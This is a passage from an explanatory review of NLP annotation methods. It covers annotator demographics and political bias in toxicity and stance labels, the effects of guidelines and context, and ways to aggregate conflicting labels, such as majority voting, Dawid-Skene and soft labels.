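Sap and colleagues also ran a more typical labelling project, in which 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave prejudiced posts lower ratings, but annotators' politics, gender and race no longer significantly predicted the ratings of those posts. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), 109 annotators labelled sexist and misogynistic posts, and their sexist attitudes, personality traits and politics all affected how readily they labelled posts as hate speech.

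The political gap also appears in gold labels. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023) had left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning crowdworkers label the same 500 Reddit comments, all of which moderators had removed. Three people from each group labelled each comment. The left-leaning group's majority vote was *toxic* for 27% of the comments, compared with 23% for the centrist group and 10% for the right-leaning group. In a separate set of 500 comments, the gap between women and men was only about three percentage points.

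Madhyastha and colleagues let each worker label at most 50 comments, so as few as 30 people could have supplied all the labels from one political group. Their significance test compares comments, so it can't show how much the result would change with other workers from the same groups.

### Does identity matter more for toxicity than for stance?

The published effects are larger for toxicity than for stance, but differences between the studies affect the comparison. Everyone in the larger study by Sap and colleagues rated the same posts, while workers in the study by Draws and colleagues labelled different search results, which would have weakened any correlation with the workers' views. Sap and colleagues also chose posts about race, on which Americans' attitudes differ sharply, while Draws and colleagues asked about zoos and social networking sites.

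There is still good reason to expect annotators' values to affect stance labels less than toxicity labels. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for annotators' own opinions, without imposing a definition of toxicity. An annotator's values are part of an honest answer to "How offensive do you find this?". Stance annotators instead report somebody else's position, so their own values should matter only if those values distort how they read the text or lead them to fill in something the writer left out.

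Even a clear definition of toxicity may not remove the political gap. Madhyastha and colleagues gave annotators a definition and accepted only people who labelled at least seven of eight examples correctly, but the gap between left and right remained large. Their definition was broad, though, and included anything "hurtful, derogatory or obscene", which leaves plenty of room for personal judgment.

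Madhyastha and colleagues also had the same annotators label the comments for sarcasm, which, like stance, concerns what the writer meant. The left-leaning group labeled 23% of the comments sarcastic by majority vote and the right-leaning group 15%, a smaller gap than for toxicity. This modestly supports the idea that annotators' politics affects their judgments of harm more than their judgments of meaning.

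Researchers could use data from Aroyo and colleagues to compare how strongly judgments of toxicity and endorsement vary with annotators' age, gender or race. The 104 annotators each judged the same 350 conversations with a pre-2023 chatbot. They answered questions about harm, about hatred towards individuals or groups, and about whether the conversation promoted brands, celebrities or products. Promoting a product is a form of endorsement, but it is very different from siding with a user in an argument. The five racial groups had between 13 and 25 members each, so only large differences between them would be clear.

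Larger and more representative samples exist for labels other than stance. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected labels from 1,484 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race. The tasks included judging offensiveness and politeness. Adding a stance question to a project of that size would be a better test than comparing separate studies.

### Why groups are a poor guide to individuals

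Even when two groups of annotators clearly differ, members of the same group can disagree with each other nearly as often as they disagree with members of the other group. Suppose that 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives would say that a reply supports the message above it. Two liberals would give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and so would two conservatives. A liberal and a conservative would give the same answer 48% of the time, which is only four points lower despite the 20-point difference between the groups.

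More generally, if a share *p* of one group and a share *q* of the other would choose a label, then

average agreement within groups − agreement between groups = (*p* − *q*)²

Small differences almost disappear when squared. A 10-point gap changes agreement by one point.

Shen and Rosé's results show the same thing. Alpha was 0.43 among left-leaning annotators, 0.37 among right-leaning ones, and 0.39 overall. Agreement was also low under Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues' first guideline, although the groups did not differ significantly. Individuals can differ much more than groups typically do. The newcomer in the mental health study, for example, marked stigma more than twice as often as either colleague.

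Group differences matter more when a project combines many labels, because using a large and varied set of annotators partly cancels out personal habits but not a bias they all share. If all the annotators are on the same side of an issue, they may agree closely and still produce biased gold labels.

Majority voting can also make a small difference between groups look larger. In the study by Madhyastha and colleagues, individual left-leaning annotators labelled 28% of comments as sarcastic, and individual right-leaning annotators 25%. After a majority vote among the three annotators in each group, this fell to 23% and 15%. The right-leaning annotators saw sarcasm almost as often, but agreed less about which comments were sarcastic, so fewer comments received two votes. The same thing happened with toxicity. 55% of comments received a toxic label from at least one left-leaning annotator and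 46% from at least one right-leaning annotator, but only 27% and 10% received one from a majority of the group.

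## What do instructions and context change?

Detailed instructions can greatly increase agreement between annotators, and showing them the surrounding conversation usually increases it a little. Either can also lead annotators to agree on the wrong label.

Before writing instructions, researchers have to decide whether annotators should give their own reading or apply a rule. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. A descriptive question about a reply might be "Do you feel that this person is agreeing?" A prescriptive guideline defines agreement and gives rules for difficult cases, which annotators follow even where they would have answered differently themselves.

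Descriptive labels suit a researcher who wants to know how people interpret a message, for example how many readers would feel that a reply was on their side. The annotators then have to represent those readers, which takes dozens or even hundreds of people per text, according to Röttger and colleagues. Prescriptive labels suit a researcher who already has a definition and needs it applied consistently. If annotators disagree under a prescriptive guideline, either somebody misapplied it or it has a gap, and the researchers can fix both. Under a descriptive guideline, the labels alone don't show whether a disagreement is a mistake or a real difference in how people read the text.

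Instructions can easily leave it unclear whose view annotators should report. In the ToxiChat instructions, Ritter and Baheti told annotators to answer from an American cultural perspective, but also to imagine how readers from other cultures and ideologies would react to offensive content. An annotator could reasonably have reported their own view, a typical American's, or that of the reader most likely to object.

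Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on hate speech. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets.

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
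| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition had no measurable effect. Annotators who had only the definition tended to disagree about the same tweets as those who gave their personal view, which suggests that they relied on their own opinions. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Roß, Rist et al., 2016) reports a similar result. Internet users who saw a definition of hate speech moved their opinions partly towards it, but their labels were no more reliable.

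Label imbalance can't explain the high kappa in the third group. The published figures imply that the rarer label made up about 20% of the answers in the first two groups and 17% in the third, so chance agreement was slightly higher with the detailed guidelines. The experiment doesn't show that detailed guidelines would help as much with stance, where annotators may disagree because the text omits information that no guideline can supply, such as the target.

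### Decisions a guideline has to make

Three published guidelines for labelling replies differ on almost every difficult case. *MMDS-Bench* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) uses seven labels for 3,482 pairs of messages and replies from X, all containing images. *TruthStance* and ToxiChat each use three labels.

| A reply that... | Ding and colleagues | *TruthStance* | Ritter and Baheti |
|---|---|---|---|
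| sincerely asks for evidence | Query | neutral | N/A |
| adds related information but takes no side | Elaborates | neutral | N/A |
| changes the subject | Unrelated | neutral | N/A |
| has two equally reasonable readings | NA | the label closest to the overall intent | no rule |
| rejects the message sarcastically | Disagree | against, if annotators go by the intent | no general rule |
| accepts the claim but not the reason given for it | the most prominent relation | fits both *for* and *against* | no rule |

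The last row shows why naming a message as the target isn't enough. In *TruthStance*, a comment is *for* if it supports the parent message's "claim or premises" and *against* if it opposes them. Suppose someone writes that voters should abandon a party because it has declined since the 1960s. The reply "It was never any good, so yes, abandon it" supports the claim but rejects the premise, so it meets both definitions. If the guideline named only the claim, the reply would be labeled *for*.

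Researchers must also choose how far up the thread the target can be. Ding and colleagues told annotators to judge a reply only against the message directly above it. This keeps the task simple, but the label doesn't show the reply's stance towards the opening post. *TruthStance* uses the same kind of label, then infers stance towards the opening post by following the chain of replies upwards. It drops every branch below a *neutral* comment because that stance can't be inferred past that point. Zubiaga and colleagues warned that such inferences can be wrong even when every reply takes a side. Asking annotators directly about the opening post, as ToxiChat does, requires more labels but avoids the inference.

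Instructions also differ in how they treat implied stance. The ToxiChat annotators used the same label for direct and indirect agreement. Villa-Cox and colleagues gave explicit and implicit stance separate labels, for six in all. *A Weakly Supervised Approach for Classifying Stance in Twitter Replies* (2021) uses nearly the same six labels but merges the explicit and implicit ones before training its models. Collecting the finer labels is safer if annotators can manage them, because researchers can merge labels later but can't split them without going back to the texts.

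If implied stance counts, annotators also need a limit on how much they may infer. Ding and colleagues asked annotators for "the minimum necessary inference to choose one label". This instruction discourages speculation, but two annotators can still disagree about which inferences are necessary.

Splitting *neutral* into several labels separates replies that have little in common, such as sincere questions and changes of subject. Ding and colleagues did this without noticeably harming agreement. Their two annotators reached an average kappa of 0.74 on 600 examples, compared with 0.76 for the two *TruthStance* annotators, who used three labels. But Ding and colleagues' annotators hardly used most of the extra labels. *Agree* and *Disagree* cover 87% of the dataset and *Elaborates* another 10%, while only 14 replies are *Neutral* and five are *Query*. Ding and colleagues had searched for contentious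 topics and removed pairs with too little information to judge, so ordinary threads would probably contain more *Neutral* and *Query* replies.

The finer labels also replaced one difficult boundary with another. Many of the disagreements were between *Agree* and *Elaborates*. A reply that adds a supporting fact but never says "I agree" could fit either label.

Annotators need a way to record that they can't decide. In ToxiChat, annotators could answer *maybe* or *not sure* about offensiveness, but for stance they had only *agree*, *disagree* and *N/A*, which meant no stance. Someone who suspected agreement but wasn't sure would probably have chosen *N/A*. Ding and colleagues instead use *NA* for replies that can't be interpreted or that have several equally reasonable readings.

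A separate flag for ambiguity may work better than a label. Besides choosing a stance, the annotators for Ding and colleagues marked whether a reply met the criteria for more than one label. The final dataset has 383 such replies, but only 47 labelled *NA*. Annotators evidently saw a second possible label much more often than they declined to choose one, and the stance labels alone would not have shown this. But the flag also requires judgment, and two annotators agreed less on the flag (a kappa of 0.61) than on stance.

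Rules on sarcasm cover what annotators should do once they have noticed it. Ding and colleagues count mockery or a rhetorical question that signals opposition as *Disagree* and reserve *Query* for sincere questions. Annotators still often split between *Disagree* and *NA* on sarcastic replies, presumably because one of them couldn't tell what the joke meant. The instruction in *TruthStance* to look past sarcasm to the substantive position is easier to misread. An annotator who read it as telling them to ignore sarcasm would label "Great plan, what could possibly go wrong?" as *for*.

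None of the three guidelines has a rule for quoted or reported opinions, although other stance projects have adopted opposite rules for them.

### Too little context and too much

Even a precise guideline is of little use if annotators can't see what a reply is about. *ConStance* measured how context affected the labels given to 562 tweets from the 2016 US election campaign. Crowdworkers judged whether each tweet's author supported Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. At least three workers labelled every tweet in each of six conditions, and no worker saw the same tweet twice. To check the labels, the researchers trained a classifier on the majority votes from each condition and compared its output with their own careful labels for 318 other users.

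| What workers saw besides the tweet | Answers matching the majority | Classifier's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 84% | 0.61 |
| name and profile picture | 83% | 0.68 |
| full profile | 82% | 0.62 |
| the author's two previous tweets | 84% | 0.71 |
| the author's two previous political tweets | 88% | 0.70 |
| the author's party registration | 88% | 0.68 |

Workers who saw only the tweet often chose the middle option, which stood for both *neutral* and *I don't know*. The researchers estimated from the pattern of answers that a perfect annotator with no context would choose it for about 35% of Trump supporters. Adding the profile did not eliminate this problem.

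Party registration had the opposite effect. Workers who saw it picked a candidate too often when the other evidence pointed to neither. The researchers inspected 90 tweets that had received different labels in different conditions, and found that workers who knew the party were often wrong because they paid too little attention to the text. Yet the party registration condition tied for the highest agreement of the six, which can happen when workers all rely on the same cue, whether or not it is right.

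How much context annotators should see depends on what the label is meant to measure. One Twitter user wrote that they were "Settling in for #debatenight" and hoped for an adult conversation, and their profile mentioned an enthusiasm for Hillary Clinton. *ConStance* treats stance as a lasting property of the user, so the profile is good evidence and *Clinton* is a sensible label. A researcher studying what the tweet itself conveyed would want *neutral*, and seeing the profile would make annotators less likely to choose it. Hiding the user's identity makes sense in that case, though in the experiment by van der Velden and colleagues, hiding who wrote party statements only slightly reduced how often people read stances into them.

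In *ConStance*, the majority labels from all six conditions matched on only 43% of the tweets. This is weaker evidence for an effect of context than it looks, because each condition had only three workers per tweet, and majority votes that small vary a good deal by chance. Across all conditions combined, 77% of answers matched the overall majority. If every worker had a 77% chance of choosing one label for a tweet and otherwise chose a particular second label, six separate votes of three would all match on about 42% of tweets, even if context had no effect. Real tweets vary in clarity, which would raise that figure and leave some room for an effect. Errors consistently leaned towards the middle without context and away from it with party registration, which is better evidence that context matters.

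### The same annotators with and without the thread

*Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) controlled more tightly for who the annotators were. Ten master's students with long experience of the task labelled 10,759 YouTube comments and replies about Covid-19 as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. In the first round, they read the comments in whole threads under the videos. Two weeks later, they labelled the same set of comments one at a time in random order. Two students labelled each comment in the first round and two different students labelled it in the second, so nobody saw the same comment twice. Any benefit from practice would have favoured the second round, which had no context.

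Agreement was still higher with context. Ljubešić and colleagues calculated each student's alpha with the other nine, and the median was 0.617 with the thread and 0.582 without it. Eight of the ten students agreed more with the others when they had the thread. The gain is modest, about the size of the differences between studies that come from using different annotators, when those differences are small.

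Context seemed to help more with replies than with comments that opened a discussion. Eight of the ten students had a higher alpha with the thread when labeling replies, which was statistically significant, and seven did when labeling opening comments, which fell just short of significance. A difference of one student is weak evidence that the two effects differ, but we would expect context to help more with replies because they depend on what came before.

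Replies remained harder to label even when the students could read the whole thread. Ljubešić and colleagues suggest that replies are more closely tied to earlier messages, so annotators have more to work out. Short length doesn't explain the difficulty, because the replies were longer on average than the opening comments (177 characters against 147). The PHEME results were similar, with replies harder to label than source tweets on every label.

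Context also changed the labels. Without it, students called comments acceptable 2.5 percentage points more often. The shift was larger for the rare violent comments. In 62 pairs of labels from the two rounds, the comment was labelled violent with context and acceptable without it, and in 23 pairs it was the other way round. For example, both students who read "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" on its own called it acceptable, while both who saw that it was posted under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress called it violent. In most such cases, the useful information came from the video's topic and the thread as a whole rather than the neighbouring comments.

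Ljubešić and colleagues acknowledge that higher agreement doesn't prove the labels made with context were better. Two students who both judged a thread aggressive might have marked its borderline comments more severely, much as crowdworkers relied on party registration. The bomb comment suggests that context often did help them understand. The researchers expect stance labels to depend on context in a similar way, but they didn't test this. To label stance, annotators need to see at least the message being answered, but how much of the thread above it they should see is an open question.

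### Recording doubt

Instead of trying to remove doubt, Li and colleagues let the 67 annotators of SCRum-9 record it through confidence scores and second choices. As mentioned earlier, counting these raised average agreement from 0.49 to 0.60, and part of that rise is automatic. How large a part depends on the measure. Li and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares two lists of weights, one weight per label:

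cosine = sum over labels of (weight from A × weight from B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If only an annotator's first choice is counted, the list has one 1 and three 0s, so the cosine is 1 if two annotators match and 0 if they don't. The figure of 0.49 is therefore raw agreement. When annotators add a second choice, their weight is spread over several labels, so two different answers can overlap.

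Suppose that a hesitant annotator puts a weight of 0.6 on the first choice and 0.4 on the second. One who is highly uncertain puts 0.4 on the first choice and 0.2 on each of the other three labels. These weights are only illustrative, but they show what happens:

| Annotator A | Annotator B | First choices only | All the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| confirming, then commenting | commenting, then confirming | 0 | 0.92 |
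| confirming, then commenting | confirming, then questioning | 1 | 0.69 |
| confirming, highly uncertain | commenting, highly uncertain | 0 | 0.86 |

The first row is a real finding, because both annotators saw the same two possibilities and only ranked them differently. In the last row, both annotators were very unsure, which the measure counts as strong agreement.

Spreading the weights also raises the score that guessing would produce. Two annotators who each picked one of the four labels at random would have an average cosine of 0.25. If both also picked a random second choice, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it would be 0.48. Only 26% of the annotations in SCRum-9 included a second answer, so if those were scattered at random, the score expected from guessing would rise less, from 0.25 to about 0.30. This increase of about 0.05 is nearly half of the observed rise of 0.11, and it would be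 larger if many annotators chose *highly uncertain*.

The confidence scale also combines the annotator's own certainty with their guess about how others would answer. A score of 3 means that the annotator is "pretty sure" but thinks there is a high chance that others would choose differently. An annotator who was certain of their own reading but expected others to disagree might therefore give a 3 and have to name a second choice they didn't believe in. Asking about the two separately would avoid this problem.

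### Training, screening and local conventions

In training, annotators often label difficult examples, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the rules. For *SPOT* (2025), a French dataset of critical interventions in online conversations, three annotators did this with ten difficult cases, and alpha was later about 0.80 on a sample of 500. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines between batches. They chose the same error type in 63% of cases in the first batch, 69% in the second and 76% in the third.

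Such gains can come from annotators understanding the task better or learning each other's habits. Both annotators of the learners' errors co-wrote the paper, and a lead author of *SPOT* supplied its gold labels. People who design a scheme together may settle a doubtful case in conversation and remember the answer, even if the written rule doesn't give it.

Discussing disagreements doesn't guarantee that a new annotator will agree with the existing ones. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, the team resolved disagreements through several rounds of discussion and revised its guidelines as a result, but raw agreement fell to 39% in the round when a new annotator joined. Comparisons between pairs of annotators suggest that the decline was mainly due to the new annotator. The two returning annotators may have shared an understanding of stigma that the guidelines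 didn't convey, although they didn't agree especially well with each other either.

Screening can have the same effect as training. A test against the researchers' labels removes careless annotators, but also careful ones who read the difficult cases differently. Li and colleagues set no fixed pass mark, which left room for judgment. But their 60 test examples were all in English, even for people hired to label Czech or Hindi. The test could show whether annotators understood the researchers' categories, but not how well they would recognise sarcasm or implied support in their own language.

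If a project needs one rule for quoted opinions, either may do, provided that it suits the purpose and readers of the dataset can find out which was used, but often they can't. *Data Annotation as Measurement* cites research from 2020 in which a third of the datasets examined had no annotation guidelines, and the rest had incomplete or inconsistent ones. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) adds that the way a guideline is structured can bias annotators, which high agreement would not reveal.

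The simplest check is to give the written guideline to a second team that has never spoken to the first. If members of each team agree with one another but the two teams disagree, the first team's agreement depended on something missing from the guideline. Comparing the teams' labels with those of untrained readers would also show how far the rules had moved the labels from ordinary readings.

### A short guideline for endorsement

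The following guideline is for labelling whether a reply endorses an earlier message. It is prescriptive and untested, so a team would need to pilot it before relying on it. For each item, the researchers first write the earlier message's claim as a single sentence. If the message makes several claims, annotators judge each one separately, which is close to labelling by dimension.

1. Read the claim, the earlier message, the reply and everything in between. Don't look up the writer or guess their politics.
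2. Choose *endorses* if the reply presents the claim as right or as the writer's own view, and *rejects* if it presents the claim as wrong. Choose *neither* if you understand the reply and it does neither of these things.
3. Choose *cannot tell* if two labels fit about equally well, and name them. Also choose it if you can't understand the reply.
4. Count an implied stance only if the reply would make little sense from someone who didn't hold it. Mark each stance as *stated* or *implied*.
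5. Go by what the writer means. Sarcastic praise is rejection.
6. Don't count quoted or reported opinions unless the writer adds their own approval or disapproval.
7. Sympathy, politeness and agreement with some other point are not endorsement.

Suppose the earlier message is "The council should ban cars from the town centre. The traffic is killing our shops." The claim to judge is that the council should ban cars from the town centre.

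One person replies, "The traffic is dreadful, and I don't blame you for being fed up." The label is *neither*, because the writer accepts the complaint and sympathises, but someone who opposed a ban could easily write the same thing. If the researchers had chosen the complaint as the claim, the label would be *endorses*.

Another replies, "The traders' association says a ban would bring customers back." This is also *neither* under rule 6. Some annotators will object that people usually pass on a favourable opinion because they share it. The reply would count as support under the rule that Mohammad and colleagues used. With rule 6, annotators will miss some people who argue by citing others, but they don't have to guess why somebody mentioned an opinion.

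The third reply, "Brilliant. Let's close the ring road next," could be enthusiasm or mockery. An annotator who has only these two messages should choose *cannot tell* and name *endorses* and *rejects* as the possible labels. If the same person had written earlier in the thread that they drove into town every day and had no other way to get there, mockery would be much more likely, and the label would be *rejects*, marked as *implied*.

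## How should conflicting labels be combined?

The best way to combine conflicting labels depends on the mistakes annotators make. When few replies take a side and annotators often miss the ones that do, a majority vote loses many real cases, and requiring fewer votes can recover most of them. No way of combining labels corrects a mistake that most annotators share. When annotators disagree for good reasons, there may be no single correct label, so researchers should publish the individual answers alongside any gold label.

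### Majority votes and lower thresholds

In *Mawqif-XT*, a majority vote produced a label for 95.6% of tweets, since at least two of the three annotators chose the same stance. For about a third of the tweets, one annotator disagreed with the other two, which the gold label alone doesn't show.

A simple model shows what a majority vote can miss. Suppose 10% of replies truly agree with the message above them, and each annotator correctly labels half of these as agreement but also wrongly labels 5% of the other replies as agreement. Assume also that annotators make mistakes independently, so if one misreads a reply, the others are no more likely to misread it.

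Two annotators would then match on 50% of the replies that truly agree (0.5² + 0.5²) and on 90.5% of the others (0.95² + 0.05²). Raw agreement would be

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.86

Each annotator would mark 9.5% of all replies, so two labels drawn at random from the pool would differ with probability 2 × 0.095 × 0.905, or 0.17. Alpha would be about 0.21. These figures are close to those for stance in ToxiChat, where raw agreement was 85.1% and alpha was 0.22.

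With 1,000 replies and five annotators, the result depends heavily on how many votes a reply needs:

| Rule | Found, of the 100 that truly agree | Wrongly marked, of the other 900 | Share of marked replies that truly agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| one annotator working alone | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| at least 1 of 5 | 97 | 204 | 32% |
| at least 2 of 5 | 81 | 20 | 80% |
| at least 3 of 5 (majority) | 50 | 1 | 98% |
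| at least 4 of 5 | 19 | 0 | over 99% |

A majority vote finds no more of the true cases than one annotator does, but it removes nearly all the false alarms. Requiring only two votes results in the fewest mistakes overall, 39 compared with 51 for the majority vote.

Two votes are enough in this model because a mark is much stronger evidence than the lack of one. Annotators are ten times as likely to mark a reply that truly agrees as one that doesn't (50% against 5%). They are only about half as likely to leave it unmarked (50% against 95%). Before anyone votes, the odds that a reply agrees are 1 to 9. After two marks and three blanks, they are

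(1 ÷ 9) × 10² × (0.5 ÷ 0.95)³ = 1.6

which is a probability of 62%. With only one mark, the probability is 8%.

This gives a reason for the rule that Baheti and colleagues used in ToxiChat, where two of five votes were enough. But it doesn't prove that they chose the best threshold, because other error rates would produce the same raw agreement and alpha:

| Truly agree | Each annotator catches | Each wrongly marks | Majority vote: found, correct | Two of five: found, correct | Marked by all five, per 1,000 |
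|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 6.4% | 81%, 95% | 96%, 58% | 7 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 50%, 98% | 81%, 80% | 3 |
| 20% | 37% | 2.8% | 26%, over 99% | 60%, 95% | 1 |

If only 5% of replies truly agreed, a majority vote would be the better rule. Agreement between pairs of annotators can't show which row is right. The last column could help, because the expected number of unanimous votes differs between rows, but a project would need thousands of replies to measure such small numbers well.

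The threshold should also depend on how the labels will be used. A team that planned to have an expert check every marked reply could require only one vote per reply. In the original model, the expert would read about 300 replies instead of 1,000 and still see 97 of the 100 that agree.

### Estimating each annotator's error rates

Counting votes treats all annotators as equally accurate. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a method that estimates how often each annotator confuses each label with each other label, and weights their answers accordingly. It works without knowing the correct labels:

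1. Start with a provisional label for each item, usually from a majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates as if the provisional labels were correct.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each item, as in the calculation of odds above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose one annotator catches half the replies that agree, as the others do, but wrongly marks 20% of the rest. A mark from this person multiplies the odds of agreement by only 2.5, instead of ten, so the method gives it less weight. This weighting would help with an annotator like the newcomer in the mental health study, who marked far more texts than the others.

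If researchers have some correct answers, they can measure annotators' error rates directly. Many stance projects have such answers because they hide test questions among the real ones. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) compares this approach with Dawid-Skene, which it describes as an approximation for when correct answers are missing.

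The method needs a lot of labeled data. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that the number of error rates to estimate grows with the number of annotators times the square of the number of possible labels. Rare labels increase the amount of data needed. At ToxiChat's ratio of about one *disagree* to 40 *neutral*, an annotator who judged 200 pairs of messages would see only four or five cases of disagreement, too few to estimate how often that person recognizes it.

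Methods more complex than majority vote aren't always more accurate. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which majority vote did better than Dawid-Skene with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators, because the more complex methods fitted noise. Few stance projects have that many annotators per text, so the result may not apply to them.

A simpler scheme raises an annotator's weight when they agree with the group and lowers it when they don't. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, points out that in one version, anyone who agrees with the group more often than not eventually reaches the maximum weight. Most annotators then have the same weight, and the scheme becomes close to a plain vote.

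### When annotators make the same mistakes

The model and the Dawid-Skene method both assume that annotators make mistakes independently, but annotators often misread the same replies. Suppose that 30 of the 900 replies that don't agree are deadpan jokes, and each annotator mistakes each joke for agreement half the time. If annotators also wrongly mark about 3.4% of the other 870, the overall rate of false marks stays at 5%.

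| | Independent mistakes | 30 misleading jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 86% | 88% |
| Alpha | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Majority vote: share of marked replies that truly agree | 98% | 77% |
| Two of five: share of marked replies that truly agree | 80% | 71% |

When annotators take the same joke seriously, they agree with each other, so agreement rises while the gold labels get worse. Adding annotators wouldn't solve this, because if a joke fools most readers, a larger panel is more likely to mislabel it.

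Dawid-Skene can make a shared mistake worse. When most annotators take a joke literally, the method treats their answer as probably correct and counts the annotator who understood the joke as mistaken. Test questions that include sarcasm, quotation and other things annotators are known to misread would give a fairer estimate of each annotator's accuracy.

### How many annotators make a reliable label?

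The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliability grows as researchers average more annotators. If *R* is the reliability of one annotator, the reliability of the average of *k* annotators is

*kR* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on 353 word pairs that people had scored for similarity from 1 to 10. They collected two new sets of 13 scores for every pair. Alpha between the two sets was 0.574 for single scores and 0.940 for averages of 13. The formula predicted the whole rise well using only two scores per pair.

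Treating ToxiChat's alphas as the reliability of one annotator gives a rough idea of how many it would need:

| | One annotator | Five annotators | Annotators needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 0.22 | 0.59 | 15 |
| Offensiveness | 0.42 | 0.78 | 6 |

The figure of 15 is only a guide, because the formula applies to averages and a stance label usually comes from a vote. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes. In the original error model, the formula gives 0.57 for five annotators. If two separate panels of five labelled the same replies, their gold labels would have an alpha of about 0.62 under the two-of-five rule and 0.46 under majority vote. The choice of threshold therefore affects reliability as well as the number of cases found.

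Averaging can also make up for less reliable annotators. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), a single expert scored texts for coherence more reliably than a single crowdworker (0.56 against 0.49), but the average of five crowdworkers was more reliable than the average of three experts (0.83 against 0.79). The higher reliability means only that another five crowdworkers would probably give similar averages. They could share a misunderstanding that the experts don't have.

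Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing reliability for both a single annotator and the panel. The first figure shows how well the labelling process works, and the second shows the reliability of the labels that later users receive.

### What discarding disputed items does

Some projects drop the items that annotators can't agree on. For *DEBAGREEMENT*, Pougué-Biyong, Semenova and colleagues (2021) collected 49,140 pairs of Reddit comments and replies from forums on subjects such as Brexit and climate change. Three to five trained annotators labelled each pair as *agree*, *neutral*, *disagree* or *unsure*. The annotators were unanimous on 33% of the pairs. The researchers removed 6,246 pairs whose final label was *unsure* or on which fewer than two thirds of the annotators agreed, which left 42,894.

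Most disputed pairs passed this filter because a two-to-one vote was enough. But the researchers had also excluded comments with fewer than ten words before labelling. That rule would remove "no she can't cos it's actually not" and many other replies that make sense only in context.

Mohammad and colleagues' 60% rule removed a larger share of their tweets, about a quarter. *A Dataset for Detecting Stance in Tweets* calls this threshold "somewhat arbitrary". The published agreement rates imply that only about half the annotators chose the most common label for a typical discarded tweet. The remaining tweets supplied both the training and test data for a competition between language-processing systems, described in *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016), so the competition never tested systems on the most disputed tweets.

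Filtering can remove the cases a project is looking for. Under the original error model, discarding every reply on which the five annotators split three to two removes only 8% of all replies, but more than 60% of those that truly agree. Raw agreement on the rest rises from 86% to 91%, so the dataset looks cleaner, but alpha falls slightly, to 0.18, because so few marked replies are left.

Filtering labels by annotator confidence removes more data on some topics than on others. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, agreement was high when at least one annotator was very confident and dropped sharply when neither was. At least one was very confident about 72% of the tweets on masks but only 52% of those on Donald Trump, so keeping only these tweets would remove nearly half of the Trump data.

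Discarding disputed items makes sense when researchers want clear examples for training annotators or for checking that a system handles easy cases. For a benchmark, they could put the disputed items in a separate test set and report results for both sets. A single accuracy score on the disputed set would mean little if its gold labels are close to random, so they should also report how often the system's answer matched each label that annotators chose.

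### One gold label or the whole distribution?

A gold label is useful when the guideline is meant to settle the answer. Some disagreement comes from mistakes, and annotators in the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues later rejected 11% of the reasons they had given for their labels. Treating such answers as valid opinions would keep the mistakes in the data. People who act on labels also often need one answer, for example to decide whether to remove a post.

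The alternative is to keep the distribution of answers. If three of five annotators choose *agree* and two choose *neutral*, a soft label records 60% *agree* and 40% *neutral*, and researchers can train a model to predict those shares. The shares may differ from the probability that each label is correct. In the error model, a reply that two of five annotators mark *agree* has a soft label of 40% *agree* but a 62% chance of truly agreeing.

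Researchers can also model each annotator separately. Zhang and Çöltekin describe two ways to do this. One gives a model a separate output for each annotator, while the other gives it a numerical profile of each annotator as an extra input. Such a model can learn that one person treats rhetorical questions as denials and another doesn't. This requires a dataset that records who gave each label and includes enough labels from each person for the model to learn their habits.

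Zhang and Çöltekin's own experiments suggest that disagreement is partly systematic. They trained models to predict from a text alone how much annotators' ratings of it would vary. For offensive, hateful and toxic language, the predictions correlated with the actual variation at about 0.3 to 0.45. Random slips would be much harder to predict. The correlations might have been higher with more annotators, since four or five ratings per text give only a rough measure of how much readers differ. The models often underestimated disagreement on the texts that divided people most sharply.

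A majority vote can also represent some annotators much better than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared individual annotators' answers with the majority label in eight tasks covering hate speech, sentiment and emotions. For disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. Some of those low scores may reflect careless work or the rarity of disgust, which can lower kappa even for good annotators. For sentiment, average kappa was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. That difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group, and the differences by politics and gender were not significant.

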